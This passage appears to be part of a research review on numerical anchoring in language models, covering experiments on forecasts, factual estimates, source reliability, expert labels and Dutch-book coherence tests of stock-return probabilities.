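Lou and Sun conclude that the stronger models are "consistently biased" by anchors. But a model that consistently follows Tom's prediction isn't necessarily biased, because Tom may have seen a weather forecast, which would make his prediction useful evidence.

Suppose Tom's errors are independent of those of a guess based on last Sunday. The earlier formula for combining forecasts then gives his prediction a weight of 0.5 if his errors are equally large, and 0.8 if they are half as large. GPT-4's average index of 0.45 is slightly too low in the first case and much too low in the second. If Tom knows nothing about the weather, any weight above zero is too high. The prompt gives no information about his record, so we can't tell which case applies.

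Tom is very unlikely to have predicted both 60°F and 76°F, so at least one prediction was probably invented for the experiment. Each high or low prompt includes only one of them, so the model cannot detect this. Lou and Sun compared the models' answers only with each other. Comparing them with the actual temperatures would show whether following such predictions helped or hurt.

The share price questions are better evidence of error. Last Tuesday's highest and lowest prices are both facts about the same day. A careful forecaster shown the high would guess somewhat below it, and one shown the low would guess somewhat above it, so the two guesses should be fairly close. They could still differ, because someone who sees only one price doesn't know how far it was from the other.

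### Four corrective instructions

Lou and Sun tried to reduce the effect on the 12 questions with predictions from Play the Future, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They tested four instructions:

- Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering.
- Principles first, in which the model states how it will work out the answer before giving it.
- Ignoring the prediction, in which the prompt tells the model to disregard it.
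- Reflection, in which the model reviews its reasoning and corrects it.

After all four attempts, the answers still followed the anchors, the p-values remained very small, and Lou and Sun saw no significant improvement. However, their t-tests only check whether a gap remains. An instruction that halved the gap could still leave a tiny p-value, so these tests can't rule out a partial benefit.

There is no strong reason to expect chain of thought or reflection to help. Tom's prediction is still in the prompt while the model reasons, so the model can just as easily write an argument that supports it. Reflection starts from a first answer that the prediction may already have shifted.

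The instruction to ignore Tom matters more because it changes what counts as an error. A user who gives it has decided that Tom's prediction should have no weight, so any remaining influence is a failure to follow the instruction, however good Tom's predictions are.

The wording makes this a weak test. The ordinary prompt never calls Tom an expert, but the "ignore" version says that the hints contain an answer "from a PTF expert", which may make his prediction more credible. It also tells the model to base its guess on "the provided information", which includes the prediction. It asks for principles before the answer too, so it combines two of the remedies. A cleaner test would add only one sentence to the ordinary prompt, telling the model to give Tom's prediction no weight.

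A very small earlier study had a similar result. According to Lou and Sun, in 2024 Jeremy Nguyen tested chain of thought and an instruction to ignore the previous conversation on five financial questions, and neither reduced anchoring consistently across models.

### Why a second, opposite anchor helps

Lou and Sun's fifth remedy was to show GPT-4 both the low and the high prediction. On 8 of the 12 questions, the model's baseline answer, given without either prediction, fell between the two, and its new answer was very close to that baseline. On the other 4, the new answer was still well away from the baseline.

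The earlier model of anchoring, in which a number moves the answer a fraction *w* of the way from the baseline *b*, explains this pattern. With both predictions in the prompt, the answer is

$$x = b + w(A_L-b) + w(A_H-b).$$

If the baseline for Ottawa is 68°F, the low prediction moves the answer by −8*w* and the high one by +8*w*, so the movements cancel whatever *w* is. Predictions of 72°F and 76°F would instead raise the answer by 4*w* and 8*w*, or 12*w* in total. An instruction to ignore a prediction works only if it makes *w* smaller, whereas a second prediction can bring the answer back to the baseline without changing *w*.

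Giving the model two numbers that cancel is of limited use as a remedy, because the experimenter has to know roughly what the model would answer without them, and could simply use that answer. The result doesn't show better judgment either, since a model that averaged 60 and 76 would also answer 68. Lou and Sun recommend collecting information from many angles, which is sensible when the sources make different errors.

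### Later models and other prompts

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and ten other models, mostly on factual quantities rather than future events. Sixty questions asked whether the answer was above or below a number before asking for an estimate. Another 40 put an irrelevant number first, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to about 61% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. It was 27% for GPT-4o, and the two reasoning models had the lowest shares.

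Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of questions that still showed a clear effect.

| Change to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Advice to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Setting standards first, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

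Only the last change clearly helped, and only for Llama. It cut the share on the above-or-below questions from 38.3% to 19.0%, but the share on the irrelevant-number questions rose from 29.0% to 33.3%. The measure for irrelevant numbers counts any large enough shift in the answer, towards the number or away from it, so some of the apparent increases may not be anchoring.

Other tests have covered more models but have not repeated the Ottawa kind of question. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested the small open models Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, and *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested small open versions of Llama and Qwen. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar on setting a launch price for a smartwatch.

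The most recent of these tests also concerns prices. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), Maxime Cohen and Eddy Hage-Youssef varied a suggested price separately from the authority of its source, which Lou and Sun did not do. They also compared suggestions made before the model's first answer with those made after it. According to the consultancy CRA, their data consist of 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. However, a recommended price is a business decision, so no later event makes it right or wrong, as happens with a forecast.

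### Corrective prompts and forecasting accuracy

The largest test of prompts on real forecasts measured accuracy instead of anchoring. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) used 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, such as whether X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the stated training cutoffs of the four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). Each model answered the questions with 38 prompts: a plain request for a probability and 37 variations on it.

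One variation added a warning against anchoring, "Ensure that your prediction is not influenced by initial values or assumptions," and an instruction to focus only on the evidence provided. The average Brier score was 0.001 worse than with the plain prompt, a difference well within the range expected by chance. The warning seemed to make the models more cautious. Their forecasts were on average 11.9 percentage points from 50%, the closest of any prompt, compared with 13.4 for the plain one. This may be because the prompt provided no evidence for them to focus on.

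Schoenegger and colleagues did not include anyone else's estimate in the questions, so there was no anchor for the warning to counteract. The warning might reduce the influence of an analyst's figure and still make no difference in this test. The comparison could also miss fairly large effects on accuracy. Its standard error was about 0.0055, so a change in the Brier score had to reach about 0.011 to be distinguishable from chance. Moving every forecast 10 percentage points away from the true probability would worsen the expected score by only 0.01.

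Another prompt, with nearly the opposite advice, asked the model how often similar events had happened and told it to start from that frequency and adjust for the case at hand. This is anchoring and adjustment with a relevant starting point. The average Brier score improved by 0.011. That improvement was not significant in the main analysis after correction for the number of prompts, but a similar improvement was significant in a simpler analysis.

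Two prompts clearly reduced accuracy. One told the model to update a starting probability step by step with Bayes' rule, which worsened the Brier score by 0.030, as much as moving every forecast about 17 percentage points from the true probability. The other told it to give five candidate answers and choose between them, which worsened the score by 0.033. Schoenegger and colleagues then tested combinations of the more promising prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. None of the combinations reliably improved the forecasts.

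## The same number from a random generator and from a reliable source

Jhang gave newer models the same number from a source that could know the answer and from one that couldn't, a comparison missing from Lou and Sun's experiment. The questions were about factual quantities, not future events.

### Fifty facts, two figures and two sources

Jhang used 50 questions with known true answers, taking 30 from the dataset of Huang and colleagues and writing the other 20. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor is the true answer divided by 1.5. Each anchor appears in one prompt as the output of an unrelated random number generator and in another as a figure from a "reliable reference source". A fifth prompt contains no number. The models had no web search or other tools, and the main analysis uses one answer to each prompt.

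The anchoring index compares logarithms of the answers and anchors:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\ln x_H-\ln x_L}{\ln A_H-\ln A_L}.$$

Logarithms suit quantities of very different sizes because multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 1.5 are steps of equal length on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a bridge were 1,200 metres long, the anchors for a question about its length would be 1,800 and 800 metres.

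| Source of the number | Answer after 1,800 | Answer after 800 | Index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random generator | 1,120 | 1,080 | 0.04 |
| Reliable reference source | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.50 |

For the reliable source, the answers differ by ln(1,500/1,000), or 0.405, and the anchors by ln(1,800/800), or 0.811, which gives an index of 0.405/0.811, or 0.50. For the random generator, the answers differ by 0.036, which gives an index of 0.04. The source selectivity is the difference between the two indices, 0.46.

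The prompts may differ in more than the source. Jhang says the random number came with a question about whether the true value is higher or lower, and mentions no such question for the reliable source. If only the random number came with that question, the model had an extra reason to consider that number as a possible answer, which would tend to make selectivity look smaller than it is.

### Which models distinguished the sources

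The table gives the average indices for single answers, with 95% intervals from a bootstrap over questions. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b ran at medium reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at two reasoning effort levels, and Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Random generator | Reliable source | Selectivity |
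|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.65) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) | −0.03 (−0.25 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) | −0.05 (−1.26 to 1.14) |
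| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) | −1.32 (−2.85 to 0.04) |

Selectivity can differ slightly from the gap between the two indices, because a few answers were missing.

Gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly responded differently to the two sources. When a reliable source supplied the number, gpt-6.1-sol's answers were typically about 42% larger after the high number than after the low one (an index of 0.43). Numbers from the random generator had little or no effect on either model. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort is the only configuration whose interval for the random generator lies wholly above zero, but its index of 0.03, which corresponds to answers about 3% larger, is below the 0.10 that Jhang had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

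The results for the two open models are too noisy to interpret. Qwen3-8B's answers appear to shift more toward a number from a random generator than toward one from a reference source, but the intervals are very wide. The index has no upper or lower limit, so a few extreme answers can dominate an average over 50 questions. If a model mixed up metres and kilometres after one high number and answered 1,000 times too high, that question's index would rise by about 8.5 and the average by 0.17.

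The selectivity figures are also exploratory, although Jhang registered the study in advance. A pilot with ten other questions determined which hypotheses would get a formal test, and no test of selectivity qualified. Three anchoring tests qualified, but none gave a significant result. Two tested whether the random number moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, and the third tested whether a different answer format changed the number's effect on Claude. The intervals in the table aren't adjusted for the number of comparisons, but selectivity for gpt-6.1-sol and Claude is far enough from zero that an adjustment would hardly matter.

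### When a model should ignore both sources

If a model's own estimate of the bridge's length is already correct at 1,200 metres, it should not move towards 1,800, even if that number comes from a reliable source. The earlier formula for combining forecasts gives the source a weight of zero when the model's own error is zero. Low selectivity can therefore mean that a model can't distinguish good sources from bad ones, or that its own estimate is already accurate without them.

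Many of the questions were easy for the stronger models. In the pilot, Jhang checked 20 answers given without an anchor and found that 80% were correct for gpt-6.1-sol, 70% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and 80% at high effort, compared with 40% for gpt-oss-120b and 15% for Qwen3-8B. Gemini's indices at high effort may be near zero simply because it recalled the answers.

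Knowledge explains the other results less well. Suppose gpt-6.1-sol also knew the answer to 80% of the main questions and ignored the source on all of them. Even if it fully adopted the source's number on the remaining 20%, its average index would be only 0.20. The measured index was 0.43, so the model probably followed the source on some questions it could have answered correctly alone. The same calculation for Claude gives at most 0.30, and its measured index was 0.49. Ten pilot questions are too few to be certain of this for either model.

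Following the source in such cases can be reasonable. Someone who remembers one length for a bridge and finds another in a good reference work may well doubt their memory. In this experiment the source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, so deferring to it spoiled correct answers, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. The indices measure how much the word "reliable" influences the model, not whether the model gives reliable sources the right weight.

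A model can't already know the answer to a question about the future, so a competent analyst's figure will usually deserve some weight. If a model gave that figure no more weight than a random number, this would be much stronger evidence of poor judgment than the same result on the length of a bridge. But an analyst can only offer another forecast, while a reference work may contain the bridge's exact length, so an index of 0.49 for facts doesn't tell us what to expect for forecasts. The experiment would also need a different design, because researchers can't set anchors at 1.5 times the true answer before the outcome is known.

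Another of Jhang's experiments is closer to forecasting because it asks for probabilities that the model can't look up. It describes 32 everyday choices, such as software settings and insurance add-ons, and asks how likely one option is to be better for the person concerned. In some prompts, a random process has labelled an option as the current one. In others, an independent adviser who has reviewed the person's circumstances recommends an option. Moving the random label to the other option changed the average estimate by less than 4 percentage points in every configuration, while moving the adviser's recommendation changed it by 50 to 72 points. Even Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b distinguished the two sources here. But the adviser gave no number, so these shifts measure the response to a recommendation rather than to an anchor.

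### Five estimates instead of one

Jhang also asked every question in a second format, which required five estimates with weights that added up to 1. The final answer was their weighted average. In one answer to a probability question, gpt-6.1-sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%. The weighted average was 1.925%, while the model had answered 2% when asked for a single number.

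Asking the model for five estimates might reduce anchoring if it made the model consider values far from the anchor. Averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy. The table shows how much each index changed with this format.

| Model | Change for random generator | Change for reliable source |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-6.1-sol | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.05) | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.31) |
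| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | +0.04 (−0.04 to 0.15) | +0.02 (−0.13 to 0.19) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.00) | +0.15 (0.01 to 0.39) |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.16 (−0.79 to 1.10) | +0.30 (−0.28 to 1.15) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.61 (−1.99 to 0.77) | +0.97 (0.18 to 1.93) |

The format did not reliably reduce the influence of random numbers. The only clear reduction was for Gemini at high effort, where that influence was already close to zero. The reliable source's average influence rose in all six configurations, though the intervals for three of them include zero.

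The five estimates were probably too similar to counteract an anchor. Their typical spread was about 4% to 15%, depending on the model, whereas each anchor differed from the truth by a factor of 1.5. The model also writes all five in one reply, with the anchor and its earlier estimates still in the context. This is very different from asking five people, or from asking one person again weeks later.

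On the everyday choices, the format had nearly the opposite effect. The adviser's influence fell from 64 to 36 points for Qwen3-8B, from 50 to 27 for gpt-oss-120b and from 72 to 58 for Gemini at high effort, but hardly changed for gpt-6.1-sol. This may be because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model that would answer 95% has little room for higher alternatives, so spreading its estimates tends to pull the average towards the middle.

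Asking for more estimates can also make answers less accurate. In a follow-up, Jhang gave four models probability problems that can be solved exactly with Bayes' rule. The average error was 5.1 percentage points for a single estimate, 7.8 for five estimates without weights and 10.5 for five with weights. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8. Asking for weights increased the error mainly by changing which estimates the models wrote down, since averaging the same five estimates with equal weights gave almost the same error.

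In a pilot with four probability problems, Jhang also had GPT-4o-mini give five estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The gap between its answers after high and low irrelevant anchors fell from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. But when four other models answered similar Bayesian problems without anchors, smaller scales increased their errors by 7 to 12 points.

### Experts, friends and other models

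Jhang's anchors always appear in the question and come from a source with a generic description. Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues presented a benchmark, *AnchorBench*, at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2026. Jhang describes it as separating plausible from irrelevant anchors across several "prompt pathways", or ways an anchor can enter a prompt. A number in a document might shift a model's forecast even if the same number in a user's question does not, so a result for one pathway may not hold for another.

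Other experiments keep the advice the same and change who gives it. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions, none of them forecasts, along with a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." Other versions attributed the answers to friends or to other language models. The advice was right half the time by design.

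The table shows how often the models gave a wrong answer that nine advisers agreed on, averaged over the models. It also gives each question type's error rate without advice, since the models would have answered some of those questions wrongly anyway.

| Type of question | Wrong without advice, range over models | Followed nine wrong language models | Followed nine wrong experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
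| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16% | 37% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 4–11% | 16% | 39% |
| Moral judgment | 13–38% | 39% | 64% |

On reading comprehension, wrong answers attributed to other language models raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points, while the same answers attributed to experts raised it by about 25. Friends had roughly as much influence as other models. When an expert and a language model disagreed, the tested models usually kept their original answer, but 81–95% of the changes they made were towards the expert. When a friend and a language model disagreed, most changes were towards the language model.

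Bajaj and Tiganj call following wrong advice "harmful conformity", but the model had no information that these experts were right only half the time. For Llama 3.3 70B, they also measured the probabilities of writing "YES" and "NO". Nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97 on reading comprehension, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. Bayes' rule would justify a shift of about 7.97 if the nine experts answered independently and were each right about 71% of the time. Real experts would probably do better than that on simple reading questions, although they might share the same mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that the models respond to a source's label, but gives little reason to think they respond too strongly.

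### Reliable news sites and popular ones

Labels such as "expert" and "reliable" indicate how much to trust a source, but when the source is a named newspaper or website, the model has to judge its reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news sites, using reliability scores from an earlier combination of several rating systems. Thirteen models answered questions about factual quantities, such as the number of pupils per teacher in a given country and year. Each model then read that one of the sites had given a particular answer, and could revise its own. The answer attributed to the site was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, regardless of the site's reliability.

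The size of a model's revision barely depended on the site's reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues found rank correlations between the two of 0.02 to 0.06 across the models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the site's popularity was also small, but its average of 0.07 was about twice the 0.03 average for reliability. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models also tended to favor the source with the larger circulation or following when two sources disagreed.

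The size of a revision also depends on the question and on how far the claim is from the model's first answer, so the correlation could not realistically be near 1. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing revisions of answers to the same question after the same claim. The more reliable site produced the larger revision in only 51–52% of these pairs, where chance would give 50%.

Newer and larger models were better at judging the claims but not the sites. When its first answer was correct, GPT-5 kept it 92% of the time after reading a wrong claim, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the size of GPT-5's revisions had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability. All thirteen models are older than gpt-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the newest models may do better.

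The models had some information about the sites' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate a site before revising, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores. With this prompt, the correlation between revision size and real reliability rose to 0.09, and the correlation between revision size and the models' own ratings was 0.46. Without it, the models apparently made little use of that information. Another prompt told the models to combine their first answer with the new evidence in proportion to the site's reliability. It also helped them distinguish the sites, but made them abandon correct answers more often.

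Telling a model to disregard an untrustworthy source doesn't fully work either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two documents and to ignore the one from an untrustworthy source. Every model included a claim from that source in at least one summary.

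## A layperson's guess in a stock forecast: the Dutch book experiment

Jhang attributed estimates to a "reliable reference source" and Bajaj and Tiganj to "domain experts", both labels that invite trust. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026), Andrews and Sarkar instead used a guess of "around 70%" from a user who admits to knowing little about forecasting. They asked models real forecasting questions about the next day's return on an unnamed stock. They scored the answers by looking for contradictions between a model's own forecasts, without using the outcomes.

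### Fourteen questions about one day

The model receives the stock's last 60 daily returns, each divided by the standard deviation of all 60. If the standard deviation is 2%, a value of −1 means the stock fell by 2% that day. The next day's value falls in one of four ranges: below −1, at least 1, or one of two in between. Andrews and Sarkar built 14 events from these ranges: the four single ranges, the six pairs and the four sets of three. The list therefore includes each event's complement, which happens exactly when the event doesn't.

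Each event gets a separate session, so the model gives the probability of a value below −1 without access to its answer about a value that is not below −1. The sample is 100 stock-days, each a combination of a stock and a date.

In the anchoring part of the experiment, Andrews and Sarkar used one model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B. They inserted a short note "from the person requesting this forecast" between the returns and the question. The note had seven versions, including a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%.

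### How contradictory forecasts lose money

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes one side lose whatever happens. A bettor constructs one by treating the stated probability of each outcome as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome happens. Suppose a model gives an event a 38% chance of happening and a 70% chance of not happening. The bettor sells the model a ticket on each outcome, at 38 cents and 70 cents, for a total of $1.08. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 8 cents. The total stake is the tickets' combined face value of $2, so the sure profit is 4% of the stake.

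Forecasts are coherent if they allow no Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that no Dutch book exists if and only if a single probability distribution fits all the answers. Searching for Dutch books therefore catches every violation of the probability rules in a set of answers, including those involving many events at once.

The amount a bettor can win has no natural limit, since doubling every bet doubles the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), another test of language models' probabilities, records only whether a Dutch book exists for that reason. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at 1 instead. Their arbitrage profit is the largest sure profit within that cap:

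$$\ell(p)=\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_j\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

$p_i$ is the stated probability of event *i*, and $b_i$ is the bet on it, positive if the bettor buys tickets and negative if they sell. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event *i* happens when the return lands in range *j*, and 0 otherwise. The sum is the bettor's profit in range *j*. The minimum is the profit in the range that is worst for the bettor, and the maximum is that worst-case profit under the best set of bets. In the example, selling half a ticket on each side yields 0.5 × (0.38 + 0.70) − 0.5, or 0.04.

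Andrews and Sarkar also prove that the arbitrage profit equals the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, where size means the largest change to any single answer. For forecasts of 38% and 70%, the smallest adjustment lowers each by 4 points, to 34% and 66%, which sum to 100%.

### Why an anchor causes contradictions

Suppose a model gives an event 30% and its complement 70% without a note, and a note mentioning 70% moves both answers a fifth of the way to that number. The event's probability rises to 38% and its complement's stays at 70%, so they sum to 108% and give a bettor the sure 4% described above. A coherent forecaster who raised the event's probability by 8 points because of real evidence would also lower its complement's by 8 points.

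A single pair of probabilities may not reveal an anchor. If the phone battery had been at 50%, the same pull would have turned 30% and 70% into 34% and 66%, which are coherent because they still sum to 100%. The four single ranges would reveal the anchor, because the pull would raise the sum of their probabilities from 100% to 120%. A bettor who sold a ticket on each range would make 20 cents on a stake of $4, or 5%.

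Suppose the model's answers on all 14 events start out coherent, and a 70% anchor moves each one a fraction *w* of the way to 70%. The probabilities of the four single ranges then sum to 1 + 1.8*w*. Selling the model a ticket on each range earns 1.8*w*/4, or 0.45*w*, per unit of stake, and no other combination of the bets earns more. If *w* is one fifth, the model would lose 9% of the stake, compared with 4% on the pair alone.

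### What the notes did

Without a note, GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit was 0.002067, about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. On average, changing each answer by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have made the forecasts coherent. The notes increased the profit by up to roughly tenfold.

| Note from the requester | Change in arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Knows little about forecasting, "but my gut says the probability is around 70%" | One of the two largest increases |
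| "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." | One of the two largest increases |
| "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." | Smaller but significant increase |
| "I had coffee this morning, by the way." | Significant increase |
| "I'm honestly pretty scared about what this stock might do next." | Significant increase |
| About 10% of the person's savings are in the company | Significant increase |
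| Loves gambling and taking big risks | Not listed among the significant increases |

A tenfold increase brings the profit to only about 2 cents per dollar. If the gut-feeling note had that effect, and every answer moved by the same fraction, the formula above gives the guess a weight between 4% and 5%, far below the roughly 30% that people typically give another person's estimate.

The same average could come from a few bad mistakes. Suppose the model almost always ignored the guess, but copied the 70% for one event it would otherwise have put at 15%. The arbitrage profit for that stock-day would be 27.5 cents per dollar. Seven such mistakes in 100 stock-days would produce an average of about 2 cents.

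Arbitrage profit can't distinguish these cases, because it combines 14 answers into one number. It does give a lower bound on the largest shift. It measures the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, so it can't rise by more than the largest change in any single answer. If it rises by 0.02, at least one of the 14 answers moved by 2 points or more.

The same data also contain the shift for each event, and the average answer gives an easy check on the overall direction. The 14 events form seven complementary pairs, so any coherent set of answers averages exactly 50%. An average well above 50% after the battery note would suggest that the answers had moved towards 70%. If arbitrage profit rose but the average stayed the same, that would suggest some other disturbance.

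### Contradictions without an anchor

The direction matters because the coffee and optimism notes contain no number, yet both made the forecasts less coherent. Some of the battery note's effect may therefore come from having any stray remark in the prompt. The cleanest comparison is between the battery and coffee notes, which are equally irrelevant but differ in whether they supply a probability-like number. Andrews and Sarkar instead tested each note against the baseline with no note. The remark about savings looks like a test of personal involvement, but it also puts "10%" in the prompt.

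Relevant information also raised the arbitrage profit. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot. A headline is a good reason to change a forecast, but the revised forecasts for the 14 events should still be consistent with one another.

Models can behave as if anchored even when the prompt contains no anchor. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) asked earlier models about events set in 2025 and compared their answers with two theories of human judgment. One theory, by Costello and Watts, assumes that people judge a probability by recalling cases and misread each case with a small probability *d*. The average judgment of an event with probability *p* is then (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*, which is what an anchor at 50% with a weight of 2*d* would produce. Some of the baseline profit may come from a similar pull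 toward 50%.

Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation for the baseline figure. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs improved coherence only modestly.

### When taking the advice is coherent

Testing for coherence seems to avoid the hardest problem in testing informative anchors, which is deciding how much weight the advice deserves. If every session includes the same information, a sensible forecaster can give it any weight and still produce 14 answers that fit together.

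The gut-feeling note doesn't meet this condition. "The probability" in the note refers to whichever event the prompt asks about, so the user guesses 70% for a value below −1 in one session and 70% for a value not below −1 in another. The model sees only one guess at a time, just as Lou and Sun's models saw only one of Tom's predictions. A forecaster who gave each guess even a little weight would move towards 70% both times and end up incoherent because the user's guesses contradict each other.

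The shift therefore still counts as an error only if this user's guess carries little or no information. The disclaimer makes that reasonable to assume, but sycophancy may add to the effect because the model is trying to help the user. The battery note, by contrast, is clearly uninformative, because a phone's charge has no bearing on any of the 14 events.

A small change to the note would fix this. The user could say in every session, "My gut says there's a 70% chance that the stock rises tomorrow." A model that relied on this guess would then raise the probability of some ranges and lower that of others, and any contradiction would come from the model itself. Andrews similarly recommends keeping the model in one role when testing its coherence, because answers given in different roles need not agree.

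### Asking about all the events together

When one prompt asked for all 14 probabilities, incoherence fell to about the size of rounding errors. Asking for each event together with its complement also helped, but less. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports a similar result from an exploratory test of a Gemma model on dice rolls, whose true probabilities are known. Asking about an event and its complement in one prompt, with reasoning before the answer, reduced average incoherence to practically zero and made the estimates more accurate.

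The experiment didn't test whether asking about everything at once protects a forecast from an anchor, because the prompt with all 14 events had no note in it. With a note, the model might give answers that are consistent with each other but still shifted by the number. For instance, it might add 5 points to the chance of a rise and take 5 from the chance of a fall, which would leave the arbitrage profit at zero.

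Correcting the answers afterwards has the same weakness. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for news-based questions and their negations, and found consistency violations in 43% of cases. Four rounds of adjustment towards consistency cut this to 9%. But if an anchor has turned 30% and 70% into 38% and 70%, splitting the excess equally gives 34% and 66%. The first forecast is now 4 points too high instead of 8, and the second, which the anchor had not changed, is now 4 points too low.

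### Coherence, accuracy and the other models

A coherent forecast can be useless. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a system that chooses among three labels and always answers 1/3 for a label and 2/3 for its complement. It passes every check but provides no information about the particular case. The equivalent in this experiment would be a model that always assigned 25% to a single range, 50% to a pair and 75% to a set of three. No note would change its forecasts, and its arbitrage profit would always be zero.

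Similar advice can also affect coherence and accuracy differently. Andrews and Sarkar told the model to count how often past returns fell in each range, start from those frequencies and then apply its judgment. This greatly increased incoherence, whereas giving the model the frequencies reduced it. In a test by Schoenegger and colleagues, a similar instruction to start from past frequencies was among the few that seemed to improve accuracy.

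Both the shift and the arbitrage profit can be measured long before an event resolves. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for a stock's return on a single day 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, and found average arbitrage profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Adding the notes to these questions would extend the anchoring test to long-range forecasts.

Andrews and Sarkar measured baseline coherence for 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found considerable differences. Comparing the models requires some care because the training data for several of them may extend past the dates in the sample, and memorised outcomes would look like perfect coherence.

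Only one of the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B, received the notes, so nobody knows whether the models with the most coherent baselines are also the least affected by a note. A model with low incoherence and no note may be calculating carefully enough that a stray number wouldn't change its answers, or its coherence may depend on a prompt without stray numbers. Testing another model with all seven notes on the same stock-days would take 9,800 short answers.

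## Real analysts' forecasts and market prices shown to a model

The user in the Dutch book experiment admitted knowing little about forecasting. Professional analysts and prediction-market traders usually know a good deal, so a model has reason to move towards their figures. Researchers can also check against the actual outcomes whether the shift made the model's forecasts more accurate.

### Analysts' forecasts of company earnings

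Companies listed in the United States file a quarterly report, the Form 10-Q, in which managers discuss the business. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave this discussion to 13 language models and asked them to forecast the company's earnings per share for the next quarter. All 13 are open models with at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Eight are general-purpose, such as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, and five specialise in finance.

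The reports date from 2001 to 2024, so the models were forecasting quarters that had already ended, and their training text may include some of the results. Wang and colleagues hid company names and dates in one test of stock returns, but they don't describe doing the same for earnings.

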